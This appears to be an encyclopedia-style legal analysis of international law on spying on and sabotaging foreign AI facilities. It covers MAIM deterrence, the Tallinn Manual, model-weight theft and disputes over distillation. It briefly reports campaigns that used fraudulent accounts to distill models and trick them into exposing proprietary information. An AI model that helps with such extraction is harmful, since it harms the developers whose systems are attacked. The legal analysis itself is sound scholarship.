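# Spying on and sabotaging foreign AI facilities under international law

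## The operations in question and the law that governs them

States have long spied on one another's weapons programs, ministries and companies, and have occasionally sabotaged them. Facilities that build artificial intelligence are now possible targets of both. A government may want to watch a foreign AI laboratory, steal from it, slow it down or destroy its computers, and international law treats these acts very differently. No treaty deals with AI facilities by name, so more general law applies: the United Nations Charter, unwritten rules about sovereignty and intervention, the rules on when a state is responsible for a wrong, and, once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which limits how belligerents may fight. Nearly all of this law predates the first large AI model, and lawyers disagree about how parts of it apply to AI facilities.

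On 1 March 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. By October, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, were examining Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centers. There are also proposals for strikes outside any existing war. In September, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on a paper urging Washington to consider hitting Chinese data centers before China reaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German report that links the proposal to Jacob Stokes and the Center for a New American Security, called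 it crazy in the headline. On defense, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that the United States still lacks a clear strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI systems.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will spy on and sabotage foreign AI projects comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals if it gets there alone. It may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is complete, and a state that expects this has reason not to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction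 of the nuclear age, and they hold that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. They liken the covert sabotage to the Stuxnet malware used against Iran's nuclear enrichment program, and they think the physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

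Most of the criticism concerns whether this would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique written for the RAND Corporation. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, and each side would live under constant threat of attack by the other. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, argues that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that intelligence is the weak point, because rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough and spying to monitor a project can turn into stealing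 from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Whether the strategy is sound is a separate question from whether the acts are lawful, but the strategists often use legal terms. The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the critics had mistaken self-defence for aggression, that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. Coercion, self-defence and proportionality all have legal tests, but the reply applies none of them. The UN Charter doesn't use the term "act of war"; its terms are "use of force" and "armed attack". Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that norms will shift once governments understand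 the stakes, which may happen. For now, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, seem right that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

### An AI facility and six operations against it

A large AI data center consists of halls of specialized chips, wired together in a cluster so that many thousands of them can work on one computation. A cluster needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, mentions a Google campus under construction in Norway that will draw 840 megawatts. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Engineers keep the machines running, while the researchers who design the models may work in another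 city.

The cluster's main product is a set of numbers called the model weights. During a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, the chips adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model, while the owner still has the weights and loses only exclusivity. Developers also save intermediate versions, so, as Abecassis points out, they can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides all this into buildings and support systems, servers and network equipment, and data and applications, and argues that lawyers must judge each component separately. This advice is also useful outside war, because an operation may ruin one component and leave the others intact.

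Suppose, then, that State A fears a large training cluster in State B, which a private company owns. The two states are at peace. State A considers six operations:

1. It observes the site by satellite.
2. It recruits one of the company's employees as a spy.
3. It copies the model weights remotely.
4. It covertly spoils a training run without damaging any hardware.
5. It uses malware that destroys equipment.
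6. It hits the site with a drone or a missile.

The order resembles the ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the law groups the operations differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts stealing weights on the same rung as covertly degrading training runs, since either can make a rival lose its lead. A lawyer would separate them, because copying leaves the system working and spoiling a run does not. Operation 4 is the difficult case throughout, because the company may lose months of work and a great deal of money while every machine in the building still functions, and much of the law developed around physical damage.

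International law still applies to the cluster even though it is privately owned. Most of the rules at issue are obligations between states, so State B holds the legal claim, not the company. The law is less clear-cut when a company builds abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* examines this practice partly because such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The Amazon centers in the Gulf belonged to an American company but stood in other states, and territorial sovereignty belongs to the state where the building stands.

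### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature, so the usual starting point for identifying its rules is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Article 38 requires the court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. It also lists judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as aids to determining the law.

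Treaties bind the states that join them. The most important here is the UN Charter, whose Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force and whose Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Both the behaviour and the belief are necessary, so even if every large power spied on its rivals' laboratories, that alone would not create a right to do so.

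Covert operations are weak evidence of customary international law. A state that secretly sabotages a foreign facility and then denies it offers no legal justification for other states to accept or reject. The victim may also stay silent to hide its weakness or what it knows. The practice exists, but the record contains little evidence that states believe it is lawful. Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction about norms therefore doesn't extend to law unless governments also say openly that this kind of sabotage is lawful and other governments accept that claim.

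In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Many lawyers take this to mean that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. Others think the remark is too old and too broad to support that conclusion. On either view, a state that alleges a breach must identify the obligation the other state broke.

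### When an act counts as the state's own

A breach by State A, which lawyers call an internationally wrongful act, requires conduct that is attributable to State A and violates an obligation it owes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary international law.

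The acts of a state's own organs are acts of the state. If an officer of State A's intelligence service copies the weights, State A has copied them, even if the officer exceeded orders. A private person's conduct counts as the state's when that person acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. What the employee in operation 2 does on State A's instructions is therefore State A's act, even if the employee is a citizen of State B and on the company's payroll. If State A merely tolerates a criminal hacking group, the group's conduct does not meet this test.

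In an intermediate case, a state supports a group without commanding it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but declined to attribute the rebels' violations to it because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. Under this demanding test, a government that pays hackers and lets them choose their own targets may not be responsible for what they do, though it can still be held responsible for the help it gave them.

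Before an operation can be legally attributed to a state, someone must establish who carried it out, and for operation 4 that may be impossible. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so the company might mistake sabotage for bad luck. This may not matter for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the fear of losing the project deters a government whoever the saboteur is. State B's legal remedies do depend on attribution, since it cannot claim reparation from a culprit it cannot name. State B might also respond with a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act short of force meant to make another state stop its breach. If it targets the wrong state, it commits a breach of its own. No general rule fixes how much proof State B needs before it accuses another state. A UN group of governmental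 experts said in 2015 only that states should substantiate such accusations.

Domestic criminal law is also a separate question. State B will almost certainly have laws against espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer intrusion, and it may prosecute the employee in operation 2 and any of State A's officers it arrests, subject to any immunity they have. A conviction would not show that State A broke international law. A state also cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking an international obligation, so authorization by State A's own parliament would not be a defense under international law.

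### What changes when an armed conflict begins

An armed conflict between states begins when they resort to armed force against each other, even without a declaration of war. From then on the law of armed conflict applies. The Charter governs whether a state may resort to force at all, while the law of armed conflict governs how the parties fight and applies equally to both, whoever started it. An aggressor's pilot who bombs an ammunition depot therefore does not violate the law of armed conflict by doing so, although the war as a whole is illegal, and a state that is lawfully defending itself still may not bomb a school.

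The law on striking the cluster in State B differs greatly between peacetime and wartime. In peacetime, State A has no general right to destroy property on foreign territory, so it needs a legal justification for a missile strike, and the company's work for State B's army is not enough by itself. In wartime, the parties may attack some of each other's property and must spare the rest, so the army contract might decide whether the cluster is a lawful target. The Just Security analysis of the Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities therefore examines whether data centers qualify as lawful military objectives, and what precautions an attacker must take when civilians use them too.

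Some peacetime law still applies once an armed conflict begins. The UN Charter's limits continue to matter, and states outside the conflict keep their rights, so a belligerent cannot treat a data center in a neutral country as if it were in enemy territory. An operation can also start an armed conflict by itself. A missile strike on the cluster would very probably start one between A and B. Lawyers are less sure whether malware that wrecks equipment would, and taking satellite photographs plainly would not.

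### The Tallinn Manual

Most legal discussion of the operations that State A would conduct through computers begins with the Tallinn Manual, which grew out of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Jensen (2018) recounts in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that after the attacks, a NATO-accredited center in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, hosted a multi-year effort by international lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The first edition, published in 2013, covered the most severe operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place in war. The second, published in 2017, added sub-threshold operations, which are hostile acts short of a use of force that states face day to day. According to the CCDCOE, nineteen experts wrote the second edition under the direction of Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter.

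*Tallinn Manual 2.0* contains 154 rules, each with a commentary. It separates peacetime law from the law of armed conflict, which starts at Rule 80. Rules 15 to 18 cover attribution and related forms of responsibility. Peacetime cyber espionage appears in a chapter on operations that, in the Manual's cautious wording, international law does not regulate "per se". The Manual applies most directly to the three of State A's six options that work through computers: copying the weights, spoiling the run and destroying equipment with malware. A lawyer would look first to older and more general law for the satellite, the recruited employee and the missile.

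The Manual is not binding. States did not negotiate it, and the CCDCOE states that it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any government. Under Article 38 it belongs with the writings of scholars. It has more influence than that status suggests because for years there was little else to consult. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, observes that the drafters set out to record consensus and debate rather than drive the law, but also wanted to push states to develop it. The Netherlands sponsored the Hague Process, a series of meetings at which states commented on the second edition while the experts were still drafting it.

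Since then many states have published national position papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. States have agreed in a series of UN consensus reports that it does apply, as one speaker told the United Nations. Thailand published its position in 2025, joining 31 other states, the African Union and the European Union, according to UNIDIR's *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*. The number of states had reached 37 by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is still under a fifth of the UN's members, though the two regional organizations represent many more.

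The papers depart from the Manual on some points. The United Kingdom, for instance, rejects the view behind Rule 4 that sovereignty is a rule in its own right, which a cyber operation can violate. Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), traces another dispute, over what counts as an "attack" in wartime. The rules protecting civilians from attack apply only if an operation counts as one. All the Manual's experts agreed that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects, and Rule 92 adopts that test. Most of them also counted an operation that forces the victim to replace physical components. A minority would have included any operation that disables a system, even without damaging it. Several states have since gone further than the minority and accept that data can itself be an object, so that corrupting it may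 be an attack, while Ukraine has stayed close to the majority. On Rule 92's wording alone, spoiling a training run would not qualify as an attack.

Liivoja considers the legal significance of such papers unsettled, but holds that they count at least as a supplementary aid to interpreting treaties and as evidence of *opinio juris*, which gives them a standing the Manual lacks. When a state's published position contradicts a rule in the Manual, the position is better evidence of what that state accepts as law, though it does not settle the matter for other states.

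A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is meant to cover this material. The CCDCOE launched the project in 2021 and invited experts around the world to suggest revisions in light of state practice. Schmitt returned as director and told the University of Reading that states were now taking their own positions on how the law governs cyber activities. Work seems to have been continuing in mid-2025, judging by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), which concerns a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes. In 2026 Liivoja was still comparing national positions with the 2017 edition.

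## Spying in peacetime, including the theft of model weights

Espionage is the secret or deceptive gathering of information that its holder has not made available. The Tallinn Manual's definition of cyber espionage, which Jensen quotes, covers any act "undertaken clandestinely or under false pretenses" that uses cyber capabilities to gather, or try to gather, information. In *The Sound of Silence*, Sander (2019) distinguishes espionage, in which the intruder's code copies information without destroying anything, from a cyber attack, in which the code alters, disrupts, degrades or destroys the system or its data. On these definitions, copying a model's weights (operation 3) is espionage and spoiling a training run (operation 4) is an attack.

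State A's hackers need much the same access to the cluster for espionage as for sabotage, and an engineer who finds an intruder in the network may not know which the intruder intended. Lawyers classify the operation by what the intruder did. If the intruder only copies data, the operation is espionage, even if the same access would have allowed sabotage later.

### Permitted, forbidden or judged by its method

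No treaty prohibits peacetime espionage in general. Nearly every state punishes foreign spies under its own law, and many also spy on other states. Lawyers disagree about what this implies about the legality of spying under international law.

Some argue that states may spy because nothing forbids it, relying on the *Lotus* principle that restrictions on states cannot be presumed. They say that no treaty contains a general restriction on spying, and that a customary one could hardly have formed while so many states were spying on each other. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, made a similar argument in a 2020 speech, which the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces. He cited the lack of a treaty and the many examples of states spying, and concluded that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some physical or virtual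 intrusion into foreign territory.

However, the absence of a rule about spying does not suspend the other rules. No treaty bans spying by submarine, but a submarine that travels submerged through another state's territorial sea to spy still breaks the law of the sea. The *Lotus* judgment also restricts what states may do abroad. Terry, in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, quotes a different passage from it, according to which a state without special permission "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". State A may therefore be presumed free to act at home but face the opposite presumption in State B.

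Sander explains that some lawyers concede that spying breaches general rules but fall back on the argument that long practice has created a customary exception for it. This is harder to prove than the claim that no prohibition exists, which the other side has to rebut by producing one, because anyone who relies on an exception has to show that states accept it as law.

Terry argues the opposite, that copying data from servers in another country violates that country's sovereignty and is therefore unlawful. Only that country may exercise the functions of a state on its territory, and an intruder who manipulates the servers' software and copies their data is acting there, even when working from abroad. The act is governmental, since the country's own authorities would often need a court order to get the same data. A violation of sovereignty does not require damage, so a foreign aircraft that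 crosses a state's airspace without permission violates its sovereignty even if it harms nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials called that a clear violation of sovereignty without claiming any damage. Terry concludes that the ordinary rule applies unless states have made a special rule for cyber espionage.

The comparison with aircraft is the weak point. Aircraft and balloons physically enter the territory, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 gives each state control of its airspace. A hacker only sends signals to a machine that its owner has connected to a network. Terry acknowledges that several governments, including Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, the Czech Republic and the United States, want to see some harmful effect before they call a remote operation a violation of sovereignty.

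The Tallinn Manual's experts concluded in Rule 32 that peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", but that the way a state carries it out might. Jensen finds the rule's tone almost apologetic. The reasoning is that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, but does not exempt it from other rules either. A lawyer should therefore test each act in an operation against the rules for that kind of act, whether or not the operation is called espionage.

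The experts agreed on the rule but split on how to apply it. Most thought that copying data remotely does not violate international law, while a few thought that the copying could become severe enough to be unlawful. They also considered an agent who enters the target state, plugs a USB drive into a government computer and takes the data. None objected to taking the data itself, but a majority thought the operation violated sovereignty. The rest treated espionage as an exception to sovereignty. So on the majority's view, whether State A may lawfully take a file from State B's computer depends on where State A's agent is, which is odd because State B suffers the same loss either way.

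Rule 32 still describes the present law better than the alternatives. Ney found no general ban on spying but added that a cyber operation must meet other legal requirements, and Terry objects to the intrusion rather than to seeking information. They disagree over whether an intrusion that causes no harm violates the rule on sovereignty, which depends on what states have accepted as law.

### Whether secret practice can make law

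The International Law Commission said in its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law that confidential conduct can hardly contribute to custom until other states learn of it.

However, much espionage is no longer confidential. Leaks have exposed some of it, and a number of states have passed laws openly authorizing their agencies to spy on other states, as the Tallinn experts noted. These laws are good evidence of practice but poor evidence of *opinio juris*, because a parliament can authorize its own officers to spy abroad without believing that foreign states are legally bound to tolerate this. Most of these parliaments also make it a crime for foreigners to spy on their own states.

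Victims' reactions are more informative, and Sander has collected many of them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the agency and its allies were conducting surveillance. Only a small minority of states responded that these programs violated rules protecting states. Brazil's president called them a breach of international law, and Mexico, Indonesia and China made similar accusations. Sander finds that the statements varied and were often ambiguous, and doubts that all of them were sincere, because press reports showed some of the accusers spying in much the same way. The American government's reaction was even milder when it was the victim. After hackers took the records of some 22 million people from its personnel office, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the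 Chinese for what they did".

The legal weight of victims' silence depends on whether the general rule on sovereignty already covers remote spying. If it does, the spying state needs an exception, and silence is poor evidence that victims accept one, because they may be hiding a weakness or running the same operation elsewhere. If the rule doesn't cover harmless intrusions, the victim needs a new prohibition, which can't be established while victims stay silent. Ney used silence only to argue against a prohibition. He reasoned that because many states say nothing about well-known intrusions into foreign networks, nobody can conclude that states agree on a ban. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that states have acquired a right to spy.

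### Agents, embassies, satellites and remote access

In operation 2, State A recruits an employee of the company, who then works for it inside State B. In a similar worked example from the CCDCOE, *Scenario 09*, a foreign military unit steals trade secrets from high-tech companies with the help of an insider at one of them and a diplomat at the local embassy. The insider's spying may violate the sovereignty of the country where the companies are, but only if it is attributable to the spying state. The employee's spying in operation 2 is attributable to State A. Given this and the Tallinn majority's view of agents operating inside the target state, operation 2 is probably unlawful. State A would have a better defense if the employee had copied the files unprompted and then offered them for sale.

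State A's position is worse if it runs the employee from its embassy, because a treaty then applies. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 allows diplomats to find out about conditions in the host country by lawful means. Article 41 requires them to respect the host's laws and forbids uses of the embassy that are incompatible with its functions. The Tallinn Manual concludes that a state may not use its embassy for cyber espionage against the host. State A would therefore breach the Convention whether or not the theft also violated State B's sovereignty. The remedy is mild, since the diplomat is immune from prosecution and State B will usually just declare them *persona non grata*, which obliges State A to recall them.

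The Convention also protects embassies from being spied on. According to Sander, the German foreign ministry once indicated to Britain that tapping a diplomatic mission's communications would violate international law. Governments may be more willing to make legal accusations when they can point to a specific rule, and no comparable rule protects a company's laboratory.

Operation 1, observation from space, is clearly lawful. State B's sovereignty includes the airspace above the cluster but does not extend into orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state can claim sovereignty over outer space and all states are free to use it. A satellite that photographs the site never enters State B's territory, and State B has no general right to be left unobserved. Some arms control treaties have protected this kind of observation from interference. An aircraft that took the same photographs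 from State B's airspace without permission would violate its sovereignty. Satellite images can show State A the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they reveal little about what the chips are computing, so a government that wants to know will be tempted to use the employee or the network.

Governments disagree most about remote access to the network. France regards any unauthorized penetration of its systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty, and Iran holds a similar view of intrusions into public or private systems. The United States said in 2021 that remote operations on computers in another state are not unlawful in themselves, perhaps most clearly when they have no effects there or only trivial ones. In *Scenario 09*, the spying state is responsible for what the diplomat and the insider did on foreign soil, but not for the military unit's hacking of the companies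 from home.

State B may also set traps. All the Tallinn experts accepted honeypots, which are decoys that look valuable and let the defender study whoever breaks in. Most also accepted decoys containing malware that runs on the thief's systems after the theft. On that view, State B could leave fake weights containing malware on a server for State A to steal.

Armed conflict changes the legal position of spies more than the legality of spying. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit belligerents to gather information about the enemy. But if the enemy catches a soldier doing this in disguise on territory it controls, the soldier loses the right to be treated as a prisoner of war and may be tried as a spy. A soldier who gathers information in uniform is not a spy in this sense. A soldier who spies, returns to friendly lines and is captured later must be treated as a prisoner of war and cannot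 be punished for the earlier spying. The Tallinn Manual applies the same rule to cyber espionage, with the same territorial limit, so it would not cover an officer of State A who copied the weights from within State A.

### Timor-Leste v. Australia

The International Court of Justice has never decided whether peacetime espionage is lawful. It came closest in a provisional order, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014). On 3 December 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste and took documents and data. According to the ILA Reporter's *Timor-Leste withdraws ICJ proceedings against Australia* (2015), the two countries were then in arbitration over the validity of a treaty on the Timor Sea, after allegations that Australia had spied on the Timorese cabinet during the treaty negotiations.

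Timor-Leste argued that the papers were inviolable as the property of a sovereign state and that its communications with its lawyers were confidential. Australia replied that no general principle makes state papers inviolable and that any legal privilege gives way to national security. At this stage the court only had to decide whether the rights Timor-Leste claimed were plausible, and it found that at least some were. It reasoned that a state in arbitration or negotiations with another state would expect to prepare its case without interference from the other side, including by keeping its lawyers' advice confidential. The court thought such a right might derive from the sovereign equality of states, read together with their duty to settle disputes peacefully.

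Australia's attorney-general had promised that nobody working on the arbitration would see the material, but reserved the right to use it for national security. The court thought this left a risk of disclosure. It ordered Australia, by twelve votes to four on each point, to keep the material sealed and to make sure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It also ordered Australia, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration, future maritime negotiations or related proceedings.

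The ICJ never ruled on the merits. Australia returned the documents in May 2015, and the court removed the case from its list the next month at Timor-Leste's request. The Australian Government's *Timor-Leste* (2015), a media release, stressed that by returning them Australia did not acknowledge violating Timor-Leste's sovereign rights. The alleged bugging of the cabinet was for the arbitrators to consider, and the court said nothing about whether it was lawful.

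Sander counts the order as practice supporting rules that protect states from espionage, reasoning that Australia had plausibly violated Timor-Leste's sovereignty. That reads a lot into the order. The search took place in Australia, so nobody had entered Timorese territory, and the right the court found plausible concerned legal advice about a dispute or negotiation between the two states. That right would not help a company whose weights State A had copied. It might help State B if the two governments were negotiating limits on AI and State A intercepted advice from State B's lawyers.

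### The African Union's position

On 29 January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council issued a common position on international law in cyberspace, which the CCDCOE reproduces as *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. Paragraph 16 treats any unauthorized access by a state to IT infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful. It expressly rejects a *de minimis* threshold, a minimum level of harm below which such access would be lawful.

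The African Union also made a policy argument. States differ greatly in technical ability, so a rule that tolerates harmless intrusions would mostly benefit those able to carry them out. It drew this argument from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent and said it was collecting evidence. The International Court of Justice rejected this justification, partly because such a right would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The precedent fits the African Union's argument well because it also concerned a state seeking information on foreign territory.

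Terry believes the African Union's common position settles the matter against the Tallinn majority. The position represents 55 states, which are particularly vulnerable to cyber espionage, and it rejects a threshold, as do France and Iran. The Opinio Juris blog post *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) defends the same position. Terry also counts China and Russia as opponents of a threshold. Both objected to an article of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a violation of sovereignty because it sometimes allows one state to access computer data in another without that state's consent.

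Supporters of a threshold can reply that the common position is good evidence of what the African Union thinks the law is, but a customary rule needs general acceptance, and the governments that want a threshold have said so just as publicly. Support from China and Russia is also awkward for Terry, who describes both as well known for massive cyber espionage. The American statement of 2021 also objects that some encroachment on other jurisdictions is unavoidable because of how the internet works, so a rule without any threshold might condemn trivial contacts. The word "unauthorized" excludes some of these contacts, since nobody needs special permission to load a public web page.

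Neither side can claim that customary international law has settled whether remote espionage is lawful. The African Union's members make up more than a quarter of the UN, so their common position makes it harder to argue that states accept the practice by staying silent. But the position does not prove that a general ban exists, and the African Union itself presented its views as open to further development and encouraged its members to publish their own.

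### Economic espionage

The United States has long distinguished between spying for national security, which it practices, and stealing business secrets to help companies, which it condemns. It tried to turn this distinction into an international commitment in September 2015, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The United States and China announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, intended to give its companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

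This promise is limited in several ways. It covers theft by cyber means, not an employee carrying out documents. A government that merely fails to stop its hackers does not "knowingly support" them. Most importantly, the promise covers only theft for commercial advantage, so a government that steals the same file to assess a military threat does not break it. The commitment was also political, announced in a statement rather than a treaty.

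Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted nearly the same wording at their summit in Turkey. They wrote that no country "should" engage in such theft, which is how political norms are phrased. The CCDCOE notes that the UN governmental experts' report of the same year does not list economic espionage among its norms. The agreement between the United States and China suggests that neither government thought the law already forbade the conduct, since otherwise they could have invoked the existing rule.

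The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), protects trade secrets. Article 39 requires members to give people and companies a way to prevent others from acquiring or using their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model meet these conditions, but openly released weights are not secret because anyone can download them.

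TRIPS is usually read as requiring a state to provide remedies in its own legal system, so that a foreign company can sue a competitor there. The text does not expressly prohibit the state's intelligence service from stealing trade secrets in another country. An article from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that some experts nonetheless want to use trade law against such spying. Malawer (2015), in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, supports the idea but concedes that an effective remedy would require a creative interpretation of TRIPS. Buchan's *Cyber Espionage and International Law* has a chapter on WTO law, and the CCDCOE cites Buchan as an opponent of the majority view that economic espionage has no special status. A state accused under TRIPS could also invoke the agreement's security exception, although that covers only certain situations, such as war or another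 emergency in international relations.

Most experts find no separate prohibition of economic espionage, according to the CCDCOE, and the Tallinn experts treated it like any other espionage. No treaty clearly forbids it, states do not consistently avoid it out of legal duty, and the 2015 statements were not worded as law. Some lawyers argue that a state that steals trade secrets is acting commercially and so loses its immunity from suit in another country's courts. The CCDCOE considers it unclear whether the victim company could sue on that basis or bring a claim under an investment treaty.

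### Model weights as trade secret and strategic asset

The 2015 formula distinguishes commercial spying from security spying by its purpose, which is difficult to do with model weights. Weights are probably an AI company's most valuable trade secret, but a government may also be able to use them to plan cyberattacks, analyze intelligence or assess how dangerous a rival's model is. If State A copies the weights in operation 3 so that its scientists can test the model for military uses, the copying falls outside the commitment, but if it gives the copy to a national AI company to sell as a product, it breaks the commitment. If that company also works for the army, the same theft serves both purposes, and an outsider will struggle to show which one State A intended.

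American arguments about AI make the problem worse for Washington. Just Security argues for government action against the copying of American models on national security grounds, citing in particular the danger that frontier capabilities will reach China's military and intelligence services. This may be a good reason to protect the models, but it also suggests that a foreign government could want them for security reasons, and the American position is that international law does not prohibit spying for such reasons. A government that insists a model is a strategic asset will therefore find it harder to describe the model's theft as merely commercial.

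Whether the theft counts as commercial matters only under the political commitment and perhaps under TRIPS. Under general international law, the legality of operation 3 depends on the rule about intrusion. The Tallinn majority and the United States would find no breach if State A only copies the weights, while France, Iran and the African Union would find one as soon as it enters the network. The Tallinn minority might also find a breach, because it considers some thefts severe enough to be unlawful, and the theft of a leading model's weights is an obvious candidate.

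State B could also argue that the theft interferes with its governmental functions, which some lawyers treat as a separate way of violating sovereignty. That argument is weak if a private company owns the cluster. Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes that a state-sponsored cyberattack on a single commercial entity, such as a private bank, does not involve a state's inherently sovereign functions. The argument might be stronger if the government ran the laboratory.

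All this assumes that State A's hackers copy the weights without damaging or disrupting anything. If they crash part of the cluster on their way in, or force the company to replace equipment afterwards, the operation has effects in State B and becomes much harder to defend, even on the American view.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The main public accusations of 2026 concern a different way of copying a model, called distillation. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights, but the weaker model gains some of its abilities. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

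Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and of tricking the models into exposing proprietary information.

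The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory in September. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*) and, according to CyberScoop, described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A CNN report, published by Egypt Independent as *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), presents the accusation as one of stealing trade secrets to save money and reach the market faster.

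China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no legal basis, that distillation was a common practice and that American companies had distilled many Chinese models. The comparison is not quite fair to the extent that the American companies used models that their Chinese makers had released openly, because that is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

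The ministry has a point under international law, though. The American agencies accused companies, and under Rule 33 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, international law regulates the cyber operations of private actors only in limited cases. Washington would have to attribute the campaigns to the Chinese state, which takes more than proof that Beijing knew about them. The accusations fit domestic law better, because opening accounts under false names may breach a contract or a statute, and a court can decide that without asking whether a state was involved.

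If a state did the distilling itself, this would probably count as espionage under the Tallinn definition, because the state would gather information under false pretenses. It would still be harder to condemn than operation 3, because the questions go through an interface that the company offers to customers, the system answers as designed, and nobody copies a file from the company's servers. Even under the African Union's strict rule, lawyers would have to decide whether a customer who lies about its identity gains "unauthorized access" to infrastructure. The 2015 commitment offers little more help, because it is doubtful that answers a company sells to the public are trade secrets.

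Neither government has to win this argument before it acts, because international law allows retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that breach no obligation. The United States can generally restrict exports to the companies it accuses or bar them from its market, unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids it. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppresses Chinese AI companies on this pretext. China could take countermeasures in the legal sense only if the American action breached an obligation owed to China, but it could respond with retorsion either way.

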